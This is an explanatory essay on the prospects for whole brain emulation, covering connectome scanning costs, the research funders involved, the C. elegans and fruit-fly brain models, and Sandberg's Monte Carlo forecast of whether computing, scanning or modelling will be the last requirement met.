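A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The table multiplies the electron microscopy figures by that ratio.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Work for one microscope | 100 years | 240,000 years |
| Raw images, two bytes per voxel | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
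| Proofreading with 2023 methods | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Proofreading with an 80-fold saving | $90–260 million | $210–630 billion |

A project would need 24,000 microscopes to finish in ten years, close to the 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. The cost is less certain, since a buyer of thousands of microscopes would pay less for each than a laboratory that buys two. Schons's figure of about $100 billion for a first human map is lower partly because it starts from a lower cost for mapping a mouse brain and multiplies that by only 1,000.

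PATHFINDER saves enough proofreading time for a map of a mouse brain, but a human brain would still need about three million person-years of proofreading. Schons calculates that for a human map to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be one cent. Proofreading alone now costs 100,000 times that for a rodent neuron. A human map depends on software soon taking over nearly all proofreading, as many specialists expect.

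Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but the estimates depend on equipment that nobody has yet combined. LICONN, one such method, took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that one microscope working at that speed would take 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects data 56 times as quickly and costs $175,000–250,000. If engineers could use its optics on tissue prepared with LICONN, the work would fall to 16,000 microscope-years and the instruments would cost about $4 billion. So far, ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but at a resolution far too low to trace every neuron.

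That price also assumes one pass over the tissue. Each pass can show four to six proteins, and Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. At five per pass, 200 proteins would take 40 passes. If each pass took as long as the first, scanning would take 640,000 microscope-years, more than electron microscopy needs to map the wiring alone. Uncertainty about how much detail a model needs makes computing hard to forecast, and it therefore affects scanning too.

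Robert McIntyre of Nectome, the brain preservation company, has been far more optimistic. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which he thought a scan of every synapse in a human brain feasible within a year for under $100 million, a fortieth of the most favourable equipment estimate above. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) compare the methods in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* and conclude, more believably, that mouse maps could soon be feasible but human maps are further off.

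### Who pays, and for what

Health research funders pay for much of this work, including NIH, Wellcome and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs Janelia. When Google joined the mouse effort, *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) gave mental illness and dementia as reasons to map brains. Such funding can also disappear for reasons unrelated to brains. A change in NIH priorities in early 2025 appears to have disrupted NIH funding for a $33 million Harvard-led project to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, though the project's technical work seems to have continued without NIH money.

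Other funders hope to learn something useful for AI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the programme that produced the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. MICrONS stands for "Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks". UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, a British public grant record, includes the question of whether engineers could learn from brains how to build better AI, alongside questions about memory and disease. People who want emulation for its own sake contribute very little by comparison. The winning proposal at the Foresight workshop, a survey of scanning methods, received $3,000.

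This funding supports the medicine-first view only if medicine includes everything that health funders pay for, since scanning hardly depends on clinical devices. A laboratory with a donated brain needs consent and ethical approval, but it can change its stain, microscope or software without a clinical trial. The cubic millimetre of human cortex came from an epilepsy operation that the patient needed anyway. Scanning can therefore improve much faster than implants. Tracing a fly neuron became 35 times quicker in less time than it has historically taken to double the number of neurons researchers can record at once.

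PRISM's barcodes are an important exception because only living neurons can make the proteins, so researchers can't add them to a brain donated after death. They would have to put the viruses into a living person's brain, which would require the trials and regulatory approval that scanning otherwise avoids. For human brains, software such as PATHFINDER looks like the more practical way to reduce proofreading.

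How far health funders want to go is also unclear. Studying a disease means comparing many healthy and diseased brains, and small samples from each may often be enough. Bock, whose images made the fly map possible, is now using a $19 million project to offer electron microscopy to biologists who lack it. The Transmitter reports that he chose small comparative studies over another "Mount Everest" connectome. Wellcome does want a map of a whole mouse brain, as a reference for many smaller maps. A complete human brain map, at $100 billion or more, would be much harder to justify on medical grounds, so health research may develop the instruments but stop well short of the scan an emulation needs.

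### What cheap computing does for scanning

The worm project shows how much scanning depends on computers. In the 1970s, the team tried to trace neurons on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory and 22 megabytes of storage, but it wasn't powerful enough, so they printed the images and traced the neurons with coloured pens. By 2021, researchers with better software and automated microscopes had mapped eight worms in two years, which Jain and Lichtman describe as a forty-fold speedup.

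In the Wellcome estimate, imaging accounts for at most $300 million of the $8–22 billion total for a mouse map. Nearly all the rest pays for computers to trace neurons or for people to correct the computers' mistakes. If both became free, the map would cost roughly 25 to 75 times less. Any further savings would have to come from slicing and imaging the tissue.

Computing becomes a much larger problem at human scale. Alignment and tracing would cost $800 million for a mouse brain and 2,400 times as much, or $1.9 trillion, for a human brain. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the human figure would fall to $60 billion after ten years and $1.9 billion after twenty, even without better software. Software ten times as efficient would reduce the ten-year figure to $6 billion.

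The causes behind the two views are linked, because chips built for other markets also make brain maps cheaper for health funders. A charity that couldn't justify spending $10 billion to map a mouse brain might well spend $300 million, and its microscopes would still be available to scan larger brains.

Computing helps much less with the physical work. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up tracing, because chemistry and physics determine how long tissue takes to prepare, and because many steps have to succeed one after another. A superintelligent AI could make proofreading almost free, but by the forum essay's figures, scanning a human brain in a year would still take about 16,000 microscopes.

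## Whether scans can be turned into working models

A finished scan would show how a brain's neurons connect, but a working model also needs equations for the neurons and synapses, and numbers to put in them. The two views differ on whether medical research will finish most of this work before computers are fast enough, or whether fast computers will have to wait for it. The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, because both already have wiring maps and an ordinary computer can run simple models of either.

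### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope image doesn't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strongly. Software can often infer the main transmitter from the look of the synapse, but some neurons release more than one. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of starburst amacrine cells in the retina, which release both acetylcholine and GABA, two transmitters that often have opposite effects.

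The map also shows little about each cell's properties, such as how much input makes it fire. It can miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. And it leaves out chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and the small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift beyond the synapse and change how other cells behave.

A scan captures every synapse at one moment, but a model that learns also needs a rule for how each synapse changes with use. Researchers have to work out these rules in living tissue, though perhaps only once for each type of synapse. Synapse strengths differ from person to person, so they have to come from each person's own scan.

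Recordings from living brains can fill some of these gaps, but passively observing activity often isn't enough. If two neurons fire together, one may drive the other or a third may drive both. Many settings of a model can also reproduce the same recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effects elsewhere.

### The worm, 37 years after its map

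The 1986 map of the worm's nervous system was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the connections along the ventral cord, and earlier attempts to fill it by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest. But even where the map is good, it predicts the worm's activity poorly.

Randi and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they switched on one neuron at a time and watched the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. About 6 per cent of the pairs passed a strict test for a signal travelling from one neuron to the other.

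The team then built a model from the wiring map, basing the strength of each connection on the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on gene activity. Neuron pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more than the rest. Across all pairs, however, the model's R² score was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect match, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

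Two results help explain the failure. When the team let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without adding new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. More precise measurements of each synapse would therefore not have made this model accurate. The team also tested mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals in the usual way. The wiring predicted their activity somewhat better, which suggests that chemical signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch in normal worms.

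The test was hard because the worms were held still and were less active than normal, and because the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next. This variation limits how well any fixed model could score. Models of a few neurons can do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* fits a small core of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. But the simulations of the worm's circuits in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a later study, still leave out chemical signalling beyond the synapse.

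### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage towards its resting value of −52 millivolts plus whatever input the neuron is receiving, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade, over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron that it connects to then receives an added input of

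w = 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

By these equations, about 160 synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80 per cent of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Everything else came from the wiring map, software predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and earlier measurements of fly neurons. One simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, so computing power was not an obstacle.

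The team compared the model with real flies, using light to switch neurons on or off.

| Test | Model's prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on each of 106 cell types | 11 types extend the proboscis, 95 don't | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95 |
| Silence six cell types while the fly tastes water | All six weaken the response | Five did |
| Switch on Ir94e taste neurons, previously thought to attract flies to salt | They suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar | Correct |
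| Switch on two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, both wired to the same grooming neuron | Only one group activates it strongly | Correct |

The third and fourth results are the most impressive, because nobody could have found them by looking for direct connections on the map. The wiring also mattered. With the real connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations, but when the team shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only one of 100.

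The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. That figure slightly overstates its predictive ability, because most of the 106 cell types in the first test have no effect on the proboscis, and always predicting no effect would have been right for about 87 per cent of them. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

The model's errors were consistent with the gaps in the map. It missed the effect of the Usnea cell type, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. It also missed the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory type that probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was nothing for Phantom to silence.

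The fly model's success is compatible with the worm model's failure because the two were tested differently. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond at all, in two well-studied circuits that run from the senses to movement. They warn that the model's firing rates are probably wrong. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across most of the worm's head, which is closer to what an emulation would have to get right.

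### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video in which a virtual fly follows a taste trail, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to the launch announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, the underlying brain model is 95 per cent accurate. That figure probably refers to the 106 cell types, since the 2024 model was correct for 101 of them. The company has given no accuracy figure for the virtual fly itself.

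Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious than the announcement. The virtual fly combines the brain model by Shiu and his colleagues (Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering) with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes touch and taste signals to the matching sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. One pair of neurons steers, another type sets the walking speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body.

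Controllers separate from the brain model move the simulated fly's legs. They were trained to imitate real flies, and they turn commands such as "walk faster" into joint movements. The team set the links between neurons and commands by hand. The simulated fly has a model of the visual system, but what it sees has little effect on what it does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, although a real fly can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

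Bingni Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington answered the video with a parody, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. The team fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. All the learning took place in the trained network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired brain would have worked just as well. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that could walk and fly realistically, controlled by a network trained on real movements.

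Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, thought that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model. This is a fair objection to treating the walking as evidence, but it has less force against the feeding and grooming, because Shiu and colleagues had tested those circuits in living flies before anyone connected the model to a body. Eon could settle the matter by shuffling the connection strengths again and checking whether the virtual fly still grooms itself and finds its food. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

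How close the fly model is to an emulation depends on the standard. The website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum of nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and neurons that fire on a realistic timescale. The fly model comes close, but its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit others. This minimum is a reasonable milestone for a fly, but it is a poor one for a person because it doesn't require learning. A human emulation that met only this minimum couldn't form lasting memories.

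### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues call today's models "severely data-constrained" and consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than memory or the links between processors. Researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings of activity from the same animal, and when they do, the map usually lacks chemical information.

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in *C. elegans*. Most such recordings last minutes or hours and capture between one and 30 images a second, too few to detect single spikes. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

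The outlook is good for small animals. The report's website says neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and young zebrafish. If that data proves sufficient, projects could emulate such brains this decade, though the website's statement is only about data and sets no deadline. Shiu, one of the report's five authors, owns shares in Eon, so he has an interest in the optimistic reading. The worm gives some reason for caution about whether data is enough, since its data has been the most complete of any animal's for decades.

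Mammals need a different plan, because nobody expects to record every neuron in one. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to measure everything in small animals, learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and use those rules to estimate what a mammal's scan leaves out. This is probably the only practical way to emulate a human from a preserved brain, since its activity can no longer be recorded. But rules learned from a fly won't always hold in a mammal. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as inhibitory, which is usually right for flies, but it is the main excitatory transmitter in the mammalian brain. Researchers would have to check the rules again in mice.

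Researchers have started trying to turn brain scans into working models. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of a living mouse's visual cortex, then scanned the same tissue. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, has also built what he calls a digital twin of that part of the brain (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*).

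### What medical models copy

Medical researchers have their own reasons to model brains, and their projects are larger than any in emulation research. Markram, the critic of IBM's simulation, founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, partly to study disease. In 2009 he said that a model of a human brain could be ready in ten years. By 2015 the project had published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The researchers had no wiring map of that tissue, so they placed the synapses using rules derived from samples.

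Markram then helped to launch the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management, and the project moved away from simulating a whole brain towards shared databases, computing and medical tools. One of those tools models an epilepsy patient's brain from scans to help surgeons find where seizures begin. The model is useful, but much coarser than the simulation originally planned.

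Most newer projects start with coarse models. In November 2026 an international team published a "digital twin brain" for each of 6,986 people from 16 countries. Each model has 90 connected regions, according to the Chinese news report *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026). The team adjusted each model until its simulated MRI signal resembled that person's own, then used the settings to estimate properties such as the balance between excitation and inhibition. The models differed between healthy people and people with dementia. The team has not yet tested whether a model can predict how the person will change over time or respond to treatment.

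A model that divides the brain's 86 billion neurons into ninety regions has nearly a billion neurons in each. It could help a doctor recognise dementia, but it is too coarse to store a memory of a particular person or place.

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced the same month, will collect far more data from far fewer people. The Transmitter reports that the project, funded by private donors, plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers, or 140 hours each. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and describe natural scenes, once in a powerful MRI scanner and once in a device that picks up the brain's magnetic fields. Chan (2026) writes in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the project aims to speed up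 the detection and treatment of brain disorders.

The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful the result will be. Whatever the answers, the project is unlikely to lead to emulation, because each point in the MRI images covers thousands of neurons, and the magnetic recordings, though fast enough to follow neural activity, blur together even larger groups of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues consider non-invasive methods of this kind too coarse for emulation and discuss them only briefly. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a similar "digital twin", which predicts how brains respond to almost any sight or sound. It is a simulation rather than an emulation because it matches only what a scanner would pick up.

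A model good enough for treatment will usually not be good enough for emulation. It can average over millions of neurons and still predict whether a drug or an operation will help, just as a prosthesis can help a patient without copying the tissue it replaces. The cheapest way to improve such a model may be to train it on more patients rather than to add more detail about how the brain works.

Drug research is the strongest exception, because antidepressants and antipsychotics act on serotonin, dopamine and their receptors, which gives drug companies a reason to study the chemistry that wiring maps omit. Findings about how a receptor changes a neuron's firing would apply directly to an emulation. Surgeons who implant electrodes for epilepsy can also stimulate one spot in a human brain and record the effect at another, but only in very small areas.

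So far, though, the most useful modelling experiments have used light to control neurons in worms and flies. Health agencies pay for some of this research, and the US National Institutes of Health funded the digital sphinx. Medicine, broadly defined, is therefore helping to supply the models, although clinical work with patients has contributed much less.

### Whether brains have a level at which detail can be dropped

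Some critics think more data won't help because no level of detail would make a copy of a brain good enough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues this in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), a reply to Hanson's comparison between emulation and moving software to a new machine. Lee says a computer can imitate an old games console exactly because engineers built the console to a specification that defines which details matter. Nobody designed the brain, so there is no specification to copy. Any model of a neuron is an approximation, and Lee expects the small errors to grow across billions of neurons, as they do in weather forecasts.

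In the comments under the essay, a reader posting as Dan replied that weather models fail to predict the rain a month ahead but reproduce the climate quite well. Likewise, an emulation would need to behave as its original typically does, but not to match its every thought. Another reader added that even a perfect copy would diverge from the original as soon as the two saw different things. A third, TJ Parker, objected that small errors don't always grow into large ones. Engineers simulate new chips before making them, and those simulations are never exact either.

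These replies deal with random errors, as does Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to accept any error smaller than the brain's own noise. Systematic errors are harder to dismiss. When Shiu and colleagues made the fly's glutamate neurons excitatory instead of inhibitory in their model, false alarms in the 106-type test rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. A mistake like that changes how an emulation generally behaves as well as what it does at a given moment. Errors in the rules for learning could be worse, because each day's mistakes would remain in the synapses and affect what the emulation learned the next day. Lee is right that nobody can look up which details matter, but researchers can find out by leaving a detail out and testing what goes wrong, as they have begun to do in the fly.

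The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a wiring diagram isn't enough, because chemicals such as serotonin can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring. If the details that matter lie below the level of the neuron, a copy needs much more information, and if they extend down to molecules, emulation may be unworkable.

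Mandelbaum also considers the theory that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, though he doesn't claim it is true. If it is, an emulation might feel nothing, and he suspects that without feelings it would also have no desires and so do nothing. A copy that sat idle where the original would have acted would fail the ordinary test of behaviour, so its makers would know they had left something out.

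The argument about chemistry is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose scale includes levels for chemical concentrations and proteins. A model can also include a chemical's effects without following its molecules. An emulation that tracked the concentrations of 200 signalling chemicals in every 0.1 mm cube of brain would store about 240 billion numbers for them, roughly a thousandth of what a simple model stores for its synapses. With 0.01 mm cubes, the chemicals would need about as much memory as the synapses. Either amount is feasible. It would be harder to find out which receptors each of the 86 billion neurons carries and what each receptor does to the cell, because faster computers can't measure that.

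## Forecasts of which requirement is met last

Any forecast of the order has to combine guesses about computing, scanning and modelling. Sandberg did this in 2014 with a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. In the main version, computing is the last requirement met in 56 per cent of runs, modelling in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In another version, which uses different data on past computer prices, modelling is last in 51 per cent of runs and computing in 32 per cent.

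The median date in the main version of the 2014 model is 2064. People sometimes mistakenly credit that date to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. The roadmap's dates are for when a given budget would buy enough computing at each level of detail.

Sandberg admits that his model mostly combines his own guesses. It is still useful because the guesses are explicit, so readers can see which ones determine the order in which the requirements are met.

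### From random draws to a date

Each run starts by drawing a level of detail, which sets the computing speed an emulation needs. The draws centre on about level 5, which tracks voltages and currents within neurons, and roughly two thirds fall within one level of that.

The program then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so half the runs have less than about $32 million. It also draws a price curve, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. Computing gets cheaper quickly at first, but the improvement eventually levels off. Computing is ready in the first year when

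FLOPS per dollar × budget ≥ speed needed

Sandberg's forecast gives scanning and modelling the same starting date, chosen at random within thirty years of 2014. He took this date to be the point when research moves from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then takes about a decade, by analogy with the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten years. Modelling has a standard deviation of thirty years, because Sandberg thought it was the hardest part to predict.

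The table shows a hypothetical timeline and three variations on it. In all four, a dollar buys 10⁹ FLOPS in 2014 and the amount doubles every two and a half years, which roughly matches the price of graphics cards today. Research starts in 2028, scanning takes 12 years and modelling takes 40.

| History | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Budget | Computing | Scanning | Modelling | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
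| Original draws, level 5 | 10²² | $100 million | 2056 | 2040 | 2068 | 2068 |
| Smaller budget | 10²² | $1 million | 2072 | 2040 | 2068 | 2072 |
| Less detail, level 4 | 10¹⁸ | $100 million | 2022 | 2040 | 2068 | 2068 |
| More detail, level 6 | 10²⁵ | $100 million | 2080 | 2040 | 2068 | 2080 |

In the first row, the project needs 10¹⁴ FLOPS for each dollar, which is 100,000 times what a dollar bought in 2014. That takes about 17 doublings, or 42 years, so computing is ready in 2056. Modelling takes until 2068, so it determines the date of emulation. By then computing is about 30 times cheaper than in 2056, so the project can afford to run about 30 copies.

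Computing is the last requirement to be met if the budget is much smaller or the emulation needs one more level of detail. In the bottom row, computing might never be ready, because its price could level off before 2080.

### Why the price data change the order

The main version uses price data from a 2006 study by Koh and Magee. Earlier versions used data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and Sandberg kept the results from that data in an appendix. A second appendix replaces the S-shaped curve with an exponential, which never levels off.

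| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
| Modelling last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Runs that never succeed | 20% | 51% | None |

The percentages for the last requirement must cover only successful runs. With the Nordhaus data, computing is last in only 32 per cent, even though 51 per cent of runs fail because computing never becomes good enough. If we add those failures to the successful runs in which computing is last, computing is the obstacle in 67 per cent of all Nordhaus runs. The same calculation gives 65 per cent for the Koh and Magee data. Modelling is last in 25 per cent of all runs with one dataset and 28 per cent with the other.

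The reversal comes mostly from which runs are counted, because the two datasets imply very different limits on computing. In 2100, the median Nordhaus curve gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per dollar, while the median Koh and Magee curve gives about a trillion times more. On the Nordhaus curve, a project with $32 million would end up with about 2 × 10²² operations a second, barely enough for level 5. In about half the runs, the project can never afford enough computing, so those runs are excluded. The remaining runs tend to have simple brains or large budgets, so the computers are ready early and modelling is the last requirement met.

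With the Koh and Magee data, many of the difficult runs eventually succeed, but they succeed late, with computing as the last requirement met. This raises the share of runs in which computing comes last and makes the median date five years later. Data that are more optimistic about the distant future therefore make computing look like a bigger obstacle.

Emulation arrives before 2040 in 10 per cent of successful runs based on Nordhaus, compared with 2.4 per cent of successful runs in the main version.

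In Sandberg's model, computing is the only requirement that might never be met. Sandberg assumed that scans can eventually be turned into working emulations, since nobody can estimate the chance that they can't. The failure rates of 20 and 51 per cent are therefore not estimates of the chance that emulation is impossible, and Sandberg warned against reading them that way.

### Hanson's objection to a price floor

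Hanson objected to an earlier version, which used the Nordhaus data, because the price of computing levelled off near a floor by about 2040 and never fell again. In the failed runs, producing thoughts with proteins in a body would always be cheaper than producing them with factory-made machines. Hanson found this very hard to believe, since biology seems far from the best possible design. He accepted that progress might slow, but not that it would soon stop for good. He also objected that the largest budget never grew, as though economic growth would end.

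The first complaint is right about the cases where there is never enough computing. Their 51 per cent probability comes largely from the shape of the curve. Sandberg concedes that physical limits don't obviously imply a lowest possible price, and a rich enough society could buy more machines.

It is less clear that removing the floor helps the hardware-first view. Some runs that had failed would now succeed, but computing would be the last requirement met in nearly all of them. The exponential appendix has no floor, and computing is usually last there, with a median date half a century later. This is because a plain exponential follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. The order depends on how quickly prices fall over the next few decades, and a floor matters only if prices reach it before a project can afford its machine.

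Sandberg notes that if computing improves at a faster exponential rate, it is ready sooner, and scanning and modelling have more influence on the date. The hardware-first view depends on this faster improvement. Hanson's point about budgets also supports that view, but only slightly. If budgets grew by 3 per cent a year for fifty years, they would be about four times larger, which would bring computing forward by roughly five years at the rate used in the invented histories.

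### How much spare computing there could be

Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one arrives. He reckoned that emulated workers would begin to compete with human ones when $1 million could run one emulation. If computing is the last requirement met, $1 million would run between 0.001 and 1 emulations, because the project would have only just become able to afford its machine.

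When scanning or modelling is last, computing can keep improving for decades before that requirement is met. At least half of these results are below 1,000 emulations, but a quarter reach several billion or more, and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. Sandberg doubted how seriously to take the extreme cases, and there is good reason to discount them. The top 5 per cent of price curves give more than 3 × 10⁵² operations a second per dollar in 2100. Sandberg cites a physical estimate of 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of computer that uses single atoms as bits, so a dollar would have to buy more than three billion tonnes of that computer to match those curves.

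The model also leaves out the cost of electricity. In most runs, an emulation needs far more power than a biological brain, and in some it needs more than the world generated in 2010. Adding that cost would delay affordable computing, especially in runs where emulation arrives early and computing is already the last requirement met.

Current prices give a lower figure. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human brain model with five compartments per neuron would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips to run in real time, mainly because of the memory required. At roughly $25,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $500 million, so $1 million would buy a five-hundredth of the chips needed for one emulation.

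$1 million will buy one emulation in about 2044 if that cost halves every two years, or in about 2049 if it halves every two and a half years. There would therefore be an overhang of thousands of emulations per million dollars only if scanning or modelling took until the second half of the century, or if emulation needed less detail than assumed here.

### What has changed since 2014

The model's range of budgets, up to $1 billion, is still reasonable for a specialist project. The forum essay puts annual spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions, close to the model's median budget. But the range is too low if a large AI company or a government decides to pay, because $1 billion now looks small beside the cost of a large AI data centre.

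A project with $32 million can buy roughly 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second today, enough for the roadmap's level 4. Level 5 needs 10,000 times more, which would take 27 to 33 years at the rates above. With $1 billion, the wait falls to 17 to 21 years. These figures leave out delays in moving data between chips, so they are probably optimistic, and computing could still be the last requirement met for the most detailed version of level 5.

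Scanning looks harder than Sandberg assumed. The McGovern Institute reported an estimate that even a complete map of a mouse brain may take another 10 to 15 years. A decade might be enough to scan a human brain once the methods work, but it seems too short to develop the methods as well.

The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, although the $100 billion benchmark for mapping a human brain is at least 100 times the model's cap on a project's computing spending. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion, still far more than the computer needed to run the emulation. If the model included this cost, scanning would be the last requirement met more than 8 per cent of the time.

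Sandberg recommended checking the assumption about research starting against the large neuroscience projects then under way. Neuroscientists published forecasts that same year, and Mineault (2026) looks back at them in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*. The Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue cell types, connections and neural responses, and delivered the datasets it had promised. Mineault blames the Human Brain Project's failure partly on its focus on computing. Many of the instruments needed to measure the details of the cells didn't exist, and the project never intended to make those measurements.

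One of its later papers shows the problem. More computing had made the model larger but not much more informative. Reviewers called the results solid but thought that a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

This history fits the hardware-first order, since the simulations ran before anyone had the data to make them accurate. It also suggests that large projects can speed up measurement when they have a clear plan and a budget. Sandberg's model doesn't allow for the choice to fund such projects, because it draws the time needed for modelling without regard to spending.

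It also does not link scanning to modelling, although better scans should help researchers build better models. Adding that link would bring some of the late modelling dates forward. The level of detail, which is the draw that matters most for computing, is as uncertain as it was in 2014.

### What AI research could speed up

Neither view accounted for AI driving much of the demand for chips and doing some of the research, as it does now. If AI becomes good enough to do most scientific work, it could shorten the wait for modelling after the computers are ready.

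Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the progress in brain mapping, both by tracing neurons and by building predictive models of circuits. Proofreading is the clearest example, but AI could also design experiments, write and speed up simulation programs, and search for the model settings that best fit the data.

Growing cells and staining tissue are different. The forum essay considers how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce an emulation if it started now, and concludes that it would probably need at least a year. It would have three main jobs:

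- working out how each type of neuron behaves and changes with experience, which takes three to twelve months;
- scanning a mouse, running the model and checking it against real behaviour, which takes two to four months;
- scanning a human brain, which takes another two to four months.

The first job is slow because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Researchers would then stimulate the cells, preserve them and measure their chemistry, which destroys them. Nobody knows how many such measurements an emulation would need, but a million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

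Early hardware could bring modelling forward by making it cheaper to simulate the molecules inside a synapse, which might replace some of this work. With present methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though it may reveal more. If computing prices halved every two years, that gap would close in 20 to 27 years, even without better algorithms. AI could close it sooner by finding simpler ways to do the calculation.

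### Sixteen thousand microscopes

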